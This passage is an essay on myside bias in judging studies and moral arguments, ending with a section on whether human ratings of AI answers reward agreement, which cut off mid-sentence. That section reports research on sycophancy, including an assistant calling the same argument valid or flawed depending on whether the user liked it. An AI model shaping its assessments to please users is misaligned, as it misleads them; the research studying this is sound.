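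The survey was about extrasensory perception. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blogger's account of the paper, says that Koehler mailed materials to 195 parapsychologists, 38% of whom replied, and 131 skeptics, 30% of whom replied. Each person received a report of a made-up but typical *ganzfeld* experiment, in which someone in mild sensory deprivation tries to identify a picture that a person elsewhere is looking at. The experiments varied in quality, for instance in how well the experimenters had separated the two people, and in whether the result favored telepathy. Both groups gave better ratings to studies that supported their view. The effect was somewhat larger among the skeptics, but the difference was only marginally significant.

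In both studies, prior belief affected general judgments more than specific ones. This makes sense if people use the result as a clue to what they can't see. A report describes how the researchers randomized, so the result adds little to a judgment of the randomization. A study's overall quality also depends on things the report leaves out, such as whether anyone peeked, and a surprising result is some evidence that something went wrong.

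The reliability formula also predicts that readers with stronger opposing beliefs will disagree more about whether the source is reliable. Two readers who start at 0.9 and 0.1 should end up 0.48 apart, while two who start at 0.6 and 0.4 should end up only 0.10 apart.

Koehler concluded from a Bayesian analysis that the pattern he found may be defensible, although he also gave arguments against using a Bayesian approach to scientific judgment. If reviewers mark down every study with an unexpected result, and journals follow their advice, the published evidence will favor what the reviewers already believed. Later readers will then mistake that evidence for independent support for those beliefs.

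The Bayesian defense also doesn't justify every rating that rises with agreement. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief* (Masnick and Zimmerman), 94 people predicted a study's outcome before reading about it. Those whose belief the study confirmed rated its method more highly, which a Bayesian can justify, but they also rated the results as more important and interesting. If people trust a result, one might expect them to find it less interesting when it confirms what they already thought. Expertise doesn't necessarily reduce the effect either. In *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, Doebel and Hassani (2023) found that beliefs influenced psychological scientists more than undergraduates. That could be because scientists have better grounds for their beliefs or because they are more attached to them.

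### Counting the same doubt twice

A reader who properly lowers his opinion of a source can still misuse that lower opinion. The reader who doubted H now thinks the source is only 17% likely to be reliable, and he might go back and discount its report for that reason. If r is the probability that a source of this kind is reliable, the likelihood ratio of its report is (1 + r) ÷ (1 − r). Using 0.17 for r reduces the ratio from 3 to 1.4, so he gives H a probability of about 0.13 instead of 0.25. This counts his doubt about H twice, once as his prior and once as a reason to distrust the report. If the other reader made the same mistake, she would use a ratio of 4.6 and give H a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.96.

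But if the source then makes a claim about an unrelated topic, the readers *should* use ratios of 4.6 and 1.4. Two people with the same opinion on the second topic can therefore properly disagree about how much weight to give the source's claim, because of what it told them about the first. Someone's distrust of a newspaper may have built up this way over years, and it can be no better founded than the opinions she used to judge the earlier stories.

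Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, argue that a likelihood ratio that depends on the prior can sometimes be rational. In their model, a person replaces the proper ratio L with a perceived ratio L′. If b is her prior belief in the conclusion, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the shape of the distortion, their formula amounts to:

L′ = L × [b^γ + (1 − b)^γ] ÷ [2(1 − b)^γ]

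If γ is 0.5 and the proper ratio is 3, someone with a prior of 0.9 perceives a ratio of 6, and someone with a prior of 0.1 perceives a ratio of 2. Someone with a prior of 0.5 perceives the ratio correctly. This reproduces the agreement effect, including how it grows as beliefs get stronger.

Baccini and Hartmann justify their formula by supposing that a person who meets an argument also checks whether its conclusion fits her other beliefs. A good fit is further evidence for the conclusion, and multiplying its likelihood ratio by the argument's gives the perceived ratio. One objection is that her other beliefs should already have shaped her prior. Baccini and Hartmann agree that they do, but say that she is now judging whether the conclusion fits *in light of the argument*. That reply works if the argument makes her notice a connection she had missed. It is harder to see why such connections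 would so regularly favor what she already thought, and Baccini and Hartmann chose the probabilities of a good fit to match the formula.

Even if the justification succeeds, it concerns how sure she should be of the conclusion after considering both the argument and her other beliefs. The argument alone still has a ratio of 3, and a rater who reports 6 has counted her other beliefs as part of its strength. But the model makes the testable prediction that someone who uses the perceived ratio ends up surer of a conclusion if she hears the stronger argument for it first. In ordinary Bayesian updating, the order makes no difference.

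### Whether unconvincing evidence should change minds

Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, apply the same reasoning to voters. They describe a manager who has concluded, after reviewing an employee's work and hearing from a dozen co-workers, that the employee is doing badly. A final co-worker then says that the employee is very capable. The manager had no prior reason to trust this co-worker less than the others, but it is now much more likely that the co-worker is a poor judge, or saw the employee on an unusually good day, than that everyone else was wrong.

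Suppose each co-worker's report is independent and has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the manager starts out undecided. After twelve bad reports, the odds are 531,441 to 1 that the employee is incompetent. The good report reduces them to 177,147 to 1. It shifts the odds by the same factor as each bad report, even though the manager is right to think it mistaken.

Gerber and Green can therefore explain why unbiased people might call opposing evidence unconvincing, but their explanation depends partly on how they define "unconvincing". Because many experiments match the quality of the evidence on both sides, Gerber and Green take the word to mean that the evidence supports a conclusion that seems false. This definition makes an agreement effect inevitable. The defense doesn't apply to participants who take the question to be about the quality of the research, or who have clear instructions to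 ignore the conclusion.

Their model also implies that unconvincing evidence should still change people's minds a little. If people's estimates follow bell curves, the rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (evidence − old estimate)

The weight w is larger when the person was unsure to begin with and when the evidence is precise. Gerber and Green's test of bias is whether people who were equally unsure, and who trusted the source equally beforehand, give the evidence equal weight. They found that presidential approval rose and fell together among Democrats and Republicans from 1953 to 1988, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two parties' yearly changes.

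Bartels (2002), in *Beyond the Running Tally*, replied that unbiased learners should converge rather than merely move in parallel. Suppose two voters rate a politician's honesty at 2 and 8, and both give a weight of 0.25 to a report that puts it at 10. Their new estimates are 4 and 8.5, so the gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.5. If partisans see the same events year after year and stay equally far apart, something else must be maintaining the gap. The cause need not be biased perception, because approval depends on what people want from a president as well as on what they think he has done.

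Two people's beliefs can sometimes move further apart after they hear the same assertion, without either person making a mistake. Hahn and colleagues point out that if we believe someone is a liar, hearing him assert a claim should make us doubt it. Suppose a speaker either always tells the truth or always says the opposite. One listener gives a claim H a probability of 0.7 and thinks the speaker is 80% likely to be truthful, while another gives H 0.3 and thinks he is only 20% likely to be truthful. When the speaker asserts H, the first listener should raise her probability for H to about 0.90, and the second should lower hers to about 0.10.

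In *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp worked out when two people can properly move in opposite directions on the same evidence. They can't if they agree on how the evidence bears on the claim, but they can if they also disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means, as these listeners do about the speaker. Jern and colleagues reinterpreted several earlier experiments this way and ran one of their own, in which people tended to revise their beliefs in the predicted directions. For the older experiments, their analysis shows that some background beliefs would make polarization reasonable, but not that the participants held them.

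### Prior belief and group loyalty

Psychologists often explain the agreement effect by *motivated reasoning*, the tendency to reach conclusions one wants to reach. In *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that the usual experiments can't show that motivated reasoning is the cause. A researcher might show Democrats and Republicans the same study with a result that suits one party or the other. But the two groups also have different beliefs about the facts, so a result that suits a person's party usually fits her prior beliefs too. If she rates the study highly, either her party or her beliefs could be the reason, even though the researcher assigned the results at random.

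*What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) describes research from the 1960s in which participants saw chips drawn from a bag that contained either 60% red and 40% blue chips or the reverse, and said how likely each bag was. Their estimates moved in the right direction but not as far as Bayes' theorem requires. The participants had no stake in the answer, so a person who barely responds to a study may also be responding as people usually do, rather than showing myside bias. But this general tendency can't explain why people respond *less* to unwelcome evidence than to welcome evidence, since it should weaken their response to both.

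A better test compares people who have the same prior belief but want different things to be true. In 1987 Ziva Kunda had people read scientific evidence that coffee harms women. According to Gerber and Green, she chose coffee drinkers and nondrinkers whose opinions about the danger were roughly the same, and the women who drank coffee found the evidence less convincing. Chen and colleagues found in 1992 that arguments for a proficiency exam were less persuasive to students who would have to take it than to students who expected an exemption. Prior belief alone doesn't easily explain these results. But Kunda didn't assign anyone to drink coffee, and a drinker may know from experience that coffee has never done her noticeable harm.

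*Of preferences and priors* reports four experiments with 4,010 participants. Some participants judged the quality of a politically relevant study before knowing its results, and others after learning them. The researchers used the first group's ratings as an impartial benchmark. They found that partisans who knew the results gave biased ratings, and that what they wanted to be true and what they already believed each had an independent effect.

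The effect of prior belief isn't clearly a bias, because learning a study's result can properly change one's opinion of the study, as in the reliability example. The effect of preferences is a clearer sign of bias, since wanting a result isn't evidence that the study was good. But some of the apparent effect of preferences may come from beliefs, because the two are closely related and a questionnaire measures beliefs imperfectly.

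People's behavior suggests that they wouldn't defend all of the agreement effect. In a 1995 experiment by Schuette and Fazio, which Gerber and Green describe, participants' attitudes toward the death penalty strongly predicted how they rated research on it, except when they expected their ratings to be compared with an expert panel's. If people sincerely thought their opinions were good evidence about the quality of the research, expecting the comparison shouldn't have made much difference. But they may have guessed that the experts wouldn't share their opinions.

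### Stanovich's rule about convictions

Stanovich thinks people may properly let a prior belief affect how they judge new evidence if the belief itself came from evidence, but not if it is a conviction. For example, a chemist may properly doubt a surprising measurement because it conflicts with hundreds of earlier ones. But someone who doubts a study of immigration and crime because it conflicts with his general political outlook is treating a conviction as evidence.

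The rule is useful because Bayes' theorem includes no check on where a prior came from. A person who got a prior of 0.1 from group loyalty can do every later step correctly and still be badly wrong. The difficulty in applying the rule is telling which beliefs are convictions.

Koehler's parapsychologists and skeptics would both say that their views rest on evidence. The parapsychologists could cite earlier telepathy experiments, and the skeptics could cite physics. If both are right, the rule lets each side rate the other's studies as weaker. To forbid either side from doing this, someone would have to decide whose evidence is better, which is what they disagree about.

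Many beliefs also rest partly on evidence and partly on feeling. Suppose Carl has read enough research to justify a probability of 0.6 that the death penalty deters murder, but his feelings about murderers have pushed his estimate up to 0.9. He then reads a report that it doesn't deter murder, from the half-reliable source in the earlier example. If he uses only the 0.6 that the evidence supports, he will judge the source 44% likely to be reliable. If he uses the full 0.9, he will judge it 17% likely. The sensible reading of the rule is that he should answer 44%, but he would have to know how much of his confidence came from evidence and how much from feeling.

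Asking people probably won't identify their convictions either. In the first study of *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2020), 375 Americans rated how far they agreed with statements such as the claim that some beliefs are "too important to abandon" however good the case against them. The average score for willingness to follow evidence was about 70 out of 100, and only 19% scored at or below the midpoint. Most people apparently think their beliefs are open to revision, though some of those beliefs probably aren't.

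The hardest case is a conviction that almost everyone shares. Suppose an argument concludes that it is fine to torture a child for fun. No experiment has tested the belief that this is wrong, and people are as committed to it as to any belief they have. Under Stanovich's rule, it seems they should treat the conclusion as an open question. But surely they can reasonably be more certain that the conclusion is false than that every premise is true. So either some convictions may count against an argument, or moral intuitions are a kind of evidence.

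Stanovich's rule also can't override the limit on premises. If Carl gives abolition a 10% chance, he contradicts himself by giving the premises of a valid argument for it 60%, wherever his 10% came from. He can still say how far the argument should move someone who is undecided, but his belief about the conclusion shouldn't count in that judgment, even if it came from excellent evidence. Similarly, the chemist can be almost certain that a measurement is wrong and still report accurately how strongly it would support the new theory. Stanovich's rule is therefore useful for judging whether an argument is sound or a source reliable, but too permissive for judging strength.

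### What an experiment must hold fixed

Belief in a conclusion should not affect a judgment of whether the conclusion follows or whether a reason is relevant, so experimenters who ask for these judgments have little to control for. This makes the syllogism experiments strong evidence of error. It also strengthens Wolfe and Kurby's finding that students were more lenient toward arguments whose claims they believed. For example, the statement that television programs contain mostly males has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for whether television causes violence, so it gives that claim almost no support, whatever one thinks of television.

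When people judge the overall quality of a study, as they partly did in Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment, many more things could explain why their judgments differ. An experimenter can attribute the difference to what people want to be true only if they have the same prior belief in the conclusion, are equally sure of it, accept the same premises, and trusted the source equally before learning what it reported. Preferably, the experimenter also assigns at random who has a stake in the conclusion.

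Supporters and opponents of the death penalty who match in all these ways are hard to find, so researchers could instead compare each person with herself. Before seeing the result, Ruth could say how likely the study would be to find deterrence if the penalty deters murder, and how likely if it doesn't. Her answers imply a likelihood ratio for either result. After learning the result, she would say how far her belief had changed and how strongly the study supports its conclusion. If she gives the study less weight than her earlier answers imply only when the result is unwelcome, she has changed her standard, whatever her prior was.

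The research on colored chips is somewhat encouraging for this method. Hahn and Harris report that people's revisions fit their own estimates of the evidence better than they fit the objectively correct values. An experimenter would still need a neutral topic for comparison, since even people with nothing at stake tended to revise their beliefs too little.

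## Why moral arguments are harder to rate impartially

Ruth can check her rating of a study about deterrence against an estimate she made before seeing the result, but she can't do this for the claim that the state may never kill a defenseless prisoner, because no study could show whether it is true. She and Carl have little to judge that claim by except whether it seems right to them, and that may depend on what they already think about the death penalty.

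It is hard to say whether people are more biased about moral questions than about factual ones, because they also tend to care more about moral questions. But even if the bias is no larger, it is harder to prove and correct on moral questions.

### Grading other people's thinking about abortion

In a task that Stanovich and West published in 2008, participants graded four paragraphs, each presented as the thoughts of a student reasoning aloud about abortion. The instructions said that the students had been trying to form an opinion as a good reasoner would, but didn't tell participants to set aside their own opinions.

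According to *Myside bias*, an online description of the task, participants had said in an earlier questionnaire how far they agreed that abortion should be legal in their country. The questionnaire included other questions, which made this one less conspicuous. Of the four paragraphs, one had four statements against abortion and none for it, one had four for it and none against, and two had two of each. Experts had judged the arguments to be about equal in quality and strength.

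Stanovich and West converted the grades to numbers and calculated each person's myside bias score as the grade for their own side minus the grade for the other. Suppose Nadia, who thinks abortion should be legal, gives 9 points to the paragraph that argues only for abortion and 6 to the one that argues only against it. Her score is 9 − 6 = 3. An opponent of abortion who gave the same grades would score 6 − 9 = −3.

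On average, participants graded their own side higher. How much higher depended on what their opinion was and how strongly they held it, but not on their intelligence. A second version about lowering the drinking age gave similar results. Participants also preferred one-sided paragraphs to balanced ones, whichever side the paragraph took. Nadia does this too, giving 6 points to the paragraph she disagrees with and 5 to the balanced ones.

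In *Myside bias in thinking about abortion* (1995), Jonathan Baron asked college students to make notes on the morality of early abortion, as if for a class discussion, and then to evaluate notes by other, hypothetical students. Most rated one-sided notes higher, even when the notes took the side they opposed. Those who preferred one-sided notes also tended to write them. Baron concluded that myside bias comes partly from people's beliefs about what good thinking is.

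A rater could therefore be fair between the two sides and still reward people for considering only one. That isn't always a mistake, since notes for a class debate might reasonably defend one position. It is harder to justify in the 2008 task, because someone still forming an opinion should presumably consider both sides.

Nadia's score of 3 may also come from rejecting a premise, such as the claim that a fetus has the same right to life as a newborn baby. Comparing people who accept the same premises doesn't help much here, because hardly anyone who accepts that premise supports abortion on demand. The premise is about as controversial as the conclusion, and the experts who judged the arguments equally strong could not look up whether it is true.

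### Syllogisms with moral conclusions

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking whether a moral conclusion follows from its premises. *“My-side bias” makes it difficult for us to see the logic* (Jarrett, 2018) describes an experiment by Vladimíra Čavojová and her colleagues that did this. The researchers asked 387 people in Slovakia and Poland, mostly university students, for their views on abortion. They then gave them 36 syllogisms, some neutral and some with conclusions for or against abortion, and told them to assume that the premises were true.

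One of the conclusions, according to the student newspaper article University Observer's *Feelings care about your facts*, was that some of the things that should be supported are abortions. An invalid argument for it might go like this:

- Some medical procedures should be supported.
- All abortions are medical procedures.
- So some of the things that should be supported are abortions.

The flaw is easier to see in an argument about dogs: some dogs are spaniels, and all mastiffs are dogs, so some spaniels are mastiffs. Everyone knows that no spaniel is a mastiff, so they can tell that the argument is flawed. The conclusion of the first argument doesn't seem false to a supporter of abortion rights, who may therefore miss the flaw.

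Participants had trouble accepting valid arguments against their own view and rejecting invalid arguments for it. The effect was modest. It seemed stronger among people with more pro-life attitudes, and it was also stronger among people who had studied logic. Jarrett suggests that training may have made them more confident in accepting arguments they agreed with, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to study logic, so those people may have differed in other ways.

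People make the same errors with American political arguments. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, found in three studies that both liberals and conservatives misjudged validity in favor of their own politics. TherapyToronto's *Study looks at how ideological beliefs can affect ability to identify flawed logic* reports that participants in one study judged 16 syllogisms, half of them valid, and got 73% right on average. In another, 1,489 people were first trained in logical reasoning and still showed the bias. Calvillo, Swan and Rutchick (2019), in *Ideologically Motivated Reasoning with Political Arguments*, also found the bias among 414 people.

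These results are better evidence of error than the abortion grades, though they may understate how much moral views affect ordinary ratings. In *Logical ability and motivational mechanisms in argument evaluation*, 138 people did both formal and informal tasks, and myside bias was significantly larger in the informal ones. Having a rule for finding the right answer seems to reduce the bias somewhat, even when people apply the rule badly.

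### Using a moral principle selectively

Researchers can also show error without deciding who is right about morality by changing a detail that shouldn't matter. In *The Motivated Use of Moral Principles* (2009), Eric Uhlmann, David Pizarro and colleagues asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one innocent man to save a hundred people. In one version, the man was called Tyrone Payton and his death would save members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other, he was called Chip Ellsworth III and his death would save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra.

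Liberals were more willing to sacrifice a man named Chip than a man named Tyrone to save more lives. The names suggest that Chip is white and Tyrone is black, and the liberals apparently found the principle of saving the most lives more convincing when it didn't require killing a black man. More conservative participants showed no reliable difference. But when asked whether a military attack was acceptable even though it would unintentionally kill civilians, conservatives were more accepting if the civilians were Iraqi than if they were American, and liberals showed no reliable difference.

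If these people made a mistake, it was to give an answer that depended on the victim's race or nationality. Philosophers disagree about whether one may kill to save a greater number, so none of these people had to be wrong about that.

Participants could reply that race *does* matter here, because of how the United States has treated black people, but another of the experiments makes that reply less convincing. Liberals who saw both versions in turn showed the usual bias in their first answer, then answered the second version the same way. If they had thought race was a good reason to treat the cases differently, they could have said so. They seem to have believed they were applying a general principle, though they may just have wanted to look consistent.

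### Rating the Supreme Court's arguments

*How People Reason About Stare Decisis* (Saks and Borgida, 2026) examines the principle that courts should follow their past decisions, or precedents. Judges apply this principle to moral controversies. In 2022 the U.S. Supreme Court broke with precedent in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion that the Court had recognized in 1973. It did so again in 2024 in the much less famous *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, which ended federal agencies' power to settle the meaning of an unclear law with any reasonable reading.

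Americans recruited online read summaries of both cases and rated how strong the winning argument in each was. The table shows the share who called it very or extremely strong.

| Winning argument | Conservatives | Liberals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dobbs*: the Constitution contains no right to abortion | 57% | 12% | 45 points |
| *Loper*: courts should have more power than agencies to interpret laws | 39% | 27% | 12 points |

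Of the 124 liberals who rated the *Dobbs* argument, 67 called it "not at all strong". Only 8 of the 115 conservatives did.

If this is an agreement effect, it is very large. But participants rated only the winning arguments, so the design can't separate agreement from generosity toward the Court. Conservatives gave higher ratings in both cases. If the whole 12-point gap in *Loper* came from generosity, and the same generosity applied to *Dobbs*, 33 points of the *Dobbs* gap would remain. This subtraction is only a rough guide, because *Loper* isn't politically neutral either, and conservatives may have liked its result. Ratings of the losing arguments would have been more informative.

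The design also can't separate wanting a result from holding a legal theory. Someone who thinks the Constitution protects only rights that it mentions or that have a long history in American law has more reason to find the *Dobbs* argument strong than someone who thinks it protects personal liberty more broadly. Conservatives are more likely to hold the first theory. Some may have adopted it because of where it leads on abortion, but a single rating can't show whether they did.

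Saks and Borgida looked for two other signs of motivated reasoning and found neither. Memory for the summaries didn't depend on people's politics. The disconfirmation model predicts that people will spend longer on a result they dislike, but pro-life participants, who presumably liked the *Dobbs* result, spent about 98 seconds longer on its summary than pro-choice participants did, after adjusting for other differences.

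At first glance, the participants seem to have used precedent selectively. Liberals and conservatives were about equally supportive of following precedent in general, but whether participants would have kept the right to abortion depended on their view of abortion. The odds that a pro-life participant would keep it were about 0.15 times the odds for a similar pro-choice participant. General support for precedent was a statistically significant predictor of participants' decisions in *Loper* but not in *Dobbs*.

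That contrast is weaker than it sounds. The estimated effect of supporting precedent was 0.38 in *Dobbs* and 0.74 in *Loper*, each with a standard error of 0.37, so chance could easily explain the difference. Someone can also value precedent highly and still think a court should overturn a decision that was badly wrong, and people disagree about whether the 1973 decision was.

### When a repugnant conclusion counts against an argument

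So far a rater who marks down an argument because of its moral conclusion has looked like someone with an excuse at best. Many philosophers would say that she is using the right method. Consider this argument:

- It is always right to do whatever saves the most lives.
- A surgeon could save the most lives by killing a healthy visitor and giving his organs to five dying patients.
- So it would be right for the surgeon to kill the visitor.

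The argument is valid, and someone could describe a case in which the second premise is true. Most people respond by rejecting the first premise, even if they found it plausible a minute earlier and have no other objection to it. They are surer that the surgeon shouldn't kill the visitor than they are of any general principle about saving lives, and the premises of a valid argument can't together be more probable than its conclusion.

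John Rawls called the method behind this response *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with the moral judgments she is most confident about and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she gives up whichever seems less secure after reflection. She keeps adjusting both until they fit together, and any judgment or principle can be revised along the way.

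On this view, checking whether the conclusion is acceptable is one of the main ways to test a moral premise. An engineer can test a premise about the strength of steel by loading a beam, without knowing what anyone wants to build with it. To test the premise that saving the most lives is always right, people mostly have to look at what it would require and ask whether they can accept that. A rater who ignored the conclusion of a moral argument would lose much of the evidence about its premises.

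The defense applies to soundness but not to validity, so it doesn't justify the Slovak and Polish students' judgments. It also doesn't justify always rejecting the premise, because the method requires people to sometimes keep the premise and change their minds about the case. An experimenter can't tell from one rating whether a person ever does this, so the experimenter would have to compare her ratings of many arguments.

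Two careful people may also reach different conclusions. If Nadia is surest that women may decide what happens to their bodies, and someone else is surest that killing a fetus is wrong, each can build a consistent set of principles around that judgment. Each may then reasonably find the other's arguments unsound, without having made a mistake that could be found by using the method.

### Where moral intuitions come from

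Critics doubt that the starting judgments deserve so much trust. Peter Singer argued in 1974 that many of them may be remnants of abandoned religious systems, or of customs that once helped a group survive. Richard Brandt objected a few years later that making beliefs fit together doesn't make them more credible unless some were credible to begin with. A person's prejudices, for example, can be perfectly coherent. On this view, an intuition needs independent support before it can count against an argument.

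Rawls proposed leaving out judgments that people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. This removes some of the effect of self-interest, but the effect of upbringing is harder to remove, because someone raised to find a practice disgusting may condemn it calmly and with nothing to gain.

Loyalty to a side may also influence ratings. Eschert and Simon (2019), in *Respect and political disagreement*, asked 103 students in Kiel, Germany, to rate 36 short arguments about whether security agencies should have access to messages on social networks. Supporters who strongly identified with their side gave arguments for access an average of 5.19 out of 7 and arguments against it 3.29. Supporters who identified only weakly gave them 4.43 and 4.04, and chance could explain that difference. Opponents showed the same pattern, but in favor of arguments against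 access. People who identify strongly may also have thought harder about the issue or hold more extreme views, so loyalty may not explain the whole difference.

In a second experiment, Eschert and Simon led some students to believe that the other side respected them as equals. Among these students, stronger identification no longer reliably predicted lower ratings for that side's arguments. Respect from opponents isn't evidence about surveillance, so if it changes how strong their arguments seem, part of the original rating wasn't based on the arguments.

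A historical case shows how difficult it is to choose between trusting intuitions and demanding support for them. In about 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay on sex between men, which was then a capital crime in England. Simplified, his argument was:

- The state should punish an act only if the act does harm.
- Sex between consenting men does no harm.
- So the state should not punish it.

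Most of Bentham's contemporaries would have found the conclusion abhorrent. He never published the essay, and it first appeared in print in 1978.

A fair-minded magistrate reading the essay in 1785 might be as certain that sodomy is wicked as he is of any moral claim, and far more certain of that than of the essay's abstract first premise, that only harm justifies punishment. Reflective equilibrium seems to allow him to reject the premise and give the essay a low mark. He would be doing what people do when they reject the argument about the surgeon, and he wouldn't be doing it out of laziness.

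Bentham answered that disgust at an act isn't a reason to punish it, and he looked for actual harms. When some people claimed that the practice made men weak, he pointed to the military success of the ancient Greeks and Romans. When others claimed that it would reduce the population, he replied that monks would then deserve an even worse punishment. He found no independent support for the intuition.

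Most people in Britain today accept the conclusion, and many would probably call the argument strong. If they do so because they accept the conclusion, they are judging it no better than the magistrate did, only from a different starting judgment. The first premise is debatable, since it would seem to forbid punishing someone who secretly mutilates a corpse that nobody will ever see again. A reader who agrees with Bentham has less reason to look for such cases.

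This case also doesn't show that raters should generally trust arguments over intuitions. People remember arguments like Bentham's because they now agree with them. In the 1850s the Virginian writer George Fitzhugh argued that slavery was the best condition for laborers, black or white. Most of his contemporaries rightly rejected his conclusion about white workers.

### No outcome exposes a bad rater

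Suppose two people rate arguments that new drugs will work, and each calls 200 of them strong. Clinical trials later show that 140 of the first rater's drugs work but only 100 of the second's. A good argument can have a false conclusion, so a single failed trial would prove little, but over 200 drugs the difference is too large to attribute to chance. An employer could stop relying on the second rater, and she could learn that her judgment was poor and try to improve it.

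The first rater may have ignored the arguments and relied on her knowledge of drugs. That would be bad practice if her task was to judge argument strength, but the trials would at least show that her prior beliefs were somewhat reliable. Raters of moral arguments never get results like these. Nobody can say that Nadia or an opponent of abortion has been right about 140 of 200 moral questions, because people would count the right answers differently depending on their own views.

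Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, use a distinction from the psychologist Robert Abelson. Observation can confirm or refute *testable* beliefs, but not *distal* beliefs, such as values and ideologies. Most moral arguments contain both. When Parliament legalized sex between men in England and Wales in 1967, it sort of tested the old predictions of weakness and depopulation, and they failed. But the magistrate could have thought sodomy wicked whether or not it did any harm. He made no prediction, so nothing that happened after 1967 could have proved him wrong.

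Later agreement with a moral argument isn't a good substitute for an outcome that would test it. People may have come to agree with Bentham because they saw that he was right, or because they grew up among people who already agreed with him. Most people now regard this change in moral views as progress, but they have to judge it partly by the views it produced.

Some factual questions also lack a clear outcome. Researchers have argued for decades about whether the death penalty deters murder, and if a policy takes a century to work, nobody will know its effects soon. Moral and factual questions therefore differ partly in degree. But people who disagree about deterrence can usually describe a result that would count against their view, and they can often check a rater on easier questions of the same kind. Even easy questions about purely moral claims have answers only in the sense that nearly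 everyone agrees about them.

### What raters can still check

A rater can identify bad moral arguments without knowing the right moral answer. She can check whether the conclusion follows, whether the factual premises are true, and whether the person arguing is consistent. Many raters do less than this.

Anyone who doubts that an argument is valid can replace its terms with neutral ones, as in the argument about mastiffs. Raters can also ask for help from people who disagree with them. *When political ideology undermines logical reasoning*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, suggests that people check each other's arguments across political lines, since they are better at noticing flaws in their opponents' logic. But they may just be stricter with opposing arguments, which would lead them to catch more of the invalid ones and also reject more of the valid ones. Opponents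 are therefore useful for proposing flaws, but someone still has to check that the flaws are real.

Discussion can do some of that checking. Massolo and Traversi had psychology students in Argentina judge syllogisms alone and then in groups of four or five. Groups judged 78% of the factual syllogisms correctly, compared with 71% for individuals, and 77% of the syllogisms about abortion, compared with 67%. The groups' answers on the factual syllogisms best fitted a "truth-wins" model, in which one member with the right answer is enough to persuade the rest, while their answers on abortion best fitted a model in which the majority decides.

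In the abortion experiment, 92% of the students supported abortion rights, so few groups can have had much disagreement about the conclusions. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that good reasons persuade people less when the subject is moral. Groups also adopted a correct member's answer less often than the name of the "truth wins" model implies. When only one person in a group had originally judged a factual syllogism correctly, the group got it right just 27% of the time. Discussion didn't help people reject invalid arguments with believable conclusions either. Individuals were right about those 51% of the time and groups 44%, a difference that wasn't significant.

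People rarely disagree about whether a moral argument is valid. Adding a strong enough principle makes almost any moral argument valid, and people then disagree about the principle. Checking facts helps with some premises but not others. One of Eschert and Simon's arguments against surveillance was that governments have no control over their intelligence services, which a rater could investigate. One argument in favor was that privacy matters but fighting terrorism and crime matters more. That argument contains no facts to check, because it consists of the judgment that the two sides disagree about.

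Consistency is the most useful of these checks for bare value judgments. Bentham used it when he brought up the monks, and Uhlmann and his colleagues used it when they changed the victim's name. A researcher could test raters by giving them two arguments that rely on the same principle but favor opposite political sides. To test Nadia's view of precedent, for example, the researcher might ask about one case where following precedent protects abortion and another where it restricts it. It would be better to show the two cases far apart, or to different groups of people, because the liberals who saw both of Uhlmann's versions in a row gave a second answer that matched their biased first one.

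A consistency check still requires agreement about which differences matter. Conservatives who are more willing to accept Iraqi deaths than American ones may say that a government owes more to its own citizens. That isn't obviously wrong, and a researcher who scores the difference as an inconsistency has taken a side in a moral dispute. Finding an inconsistency also doesn't show which judgment should change. Fitzhugh thought it was inconsistent to defend slavery only for black workers, so he defended it for white workers too.

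## Whether ratings of AI answers reward agreement

A person rating an AI answer may be influenced by the user's opinion as well as her own. Suppose Carl tells a chatbot that the death penalty is the only just punishment for murder, and asks whether it agrees. Ruth, who is rating the chatbot's answers, has to choose between one that agrees with Carl and one that argues for abolition. She may choose the one that agrees with Carl because she thinks a helpful assistant should go along with the person it is helping, not because she shares his opinion.

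### Three opinions an answer can match

An answer can match what the rater believes, what the user says he believes, or what most raters believe. If raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs, they are showing the agreement effect again. A chatbot trained on their choices would learn to give Carl and Ruth the same answer, the one most raters agree with.

If raters prefer answers that match the user's belief, the chatbot would learn to tell Carl that the death penalty is just and Ruth that it isn't. This can lead to *sycophancy*, in which an AI system agrees with or praises a user when it should have corrected or qualified what they said.

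Raters can also favor the majority's belief without sharing it. A rater who supports the death penalty might choose the answer that argues for abolition because it sounds like what a company would want its product to say.

Three public datasets of people's choices between AI answers allow different tests of whether raters reward agreement. In HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers choose the more helpful of two answers as if they had written the request. Researchers can check whether the chosen answer agrees with the view in the request, but not whether the crowdworker shares that view. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote on answers to their own questions, so an answer that matches the user's belief usually matches the rater's too, and researchers can't separate the two. In Community Alignment, people in five countries choose among four answers. Researchers could compare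 countries where the majority holds different views, but the analysis described below only tests whether answers agreed with the user.

### Agreement as one feature among 23

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first asked five AI assistants to comment on short arguments, sometimes adding that the user really liked or really disliked the argument. The assistants commented more positively when the user liked it. One argument was that the sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all the visible colors. Anthropic's Claude 2 called the reasoning valid for a user who liked the argument, but said it rested on a flawed premise for a user who didn't.

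Companies had trained all five assistants partly on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the part of HH-RLHF that deals with helpfulness. For each pair, they had the language model GPT-4 say which answer was more truthful, which was more polite, which agreed better with the user, and so on for 23 features. They then predicted people's choices with a logistic regression:

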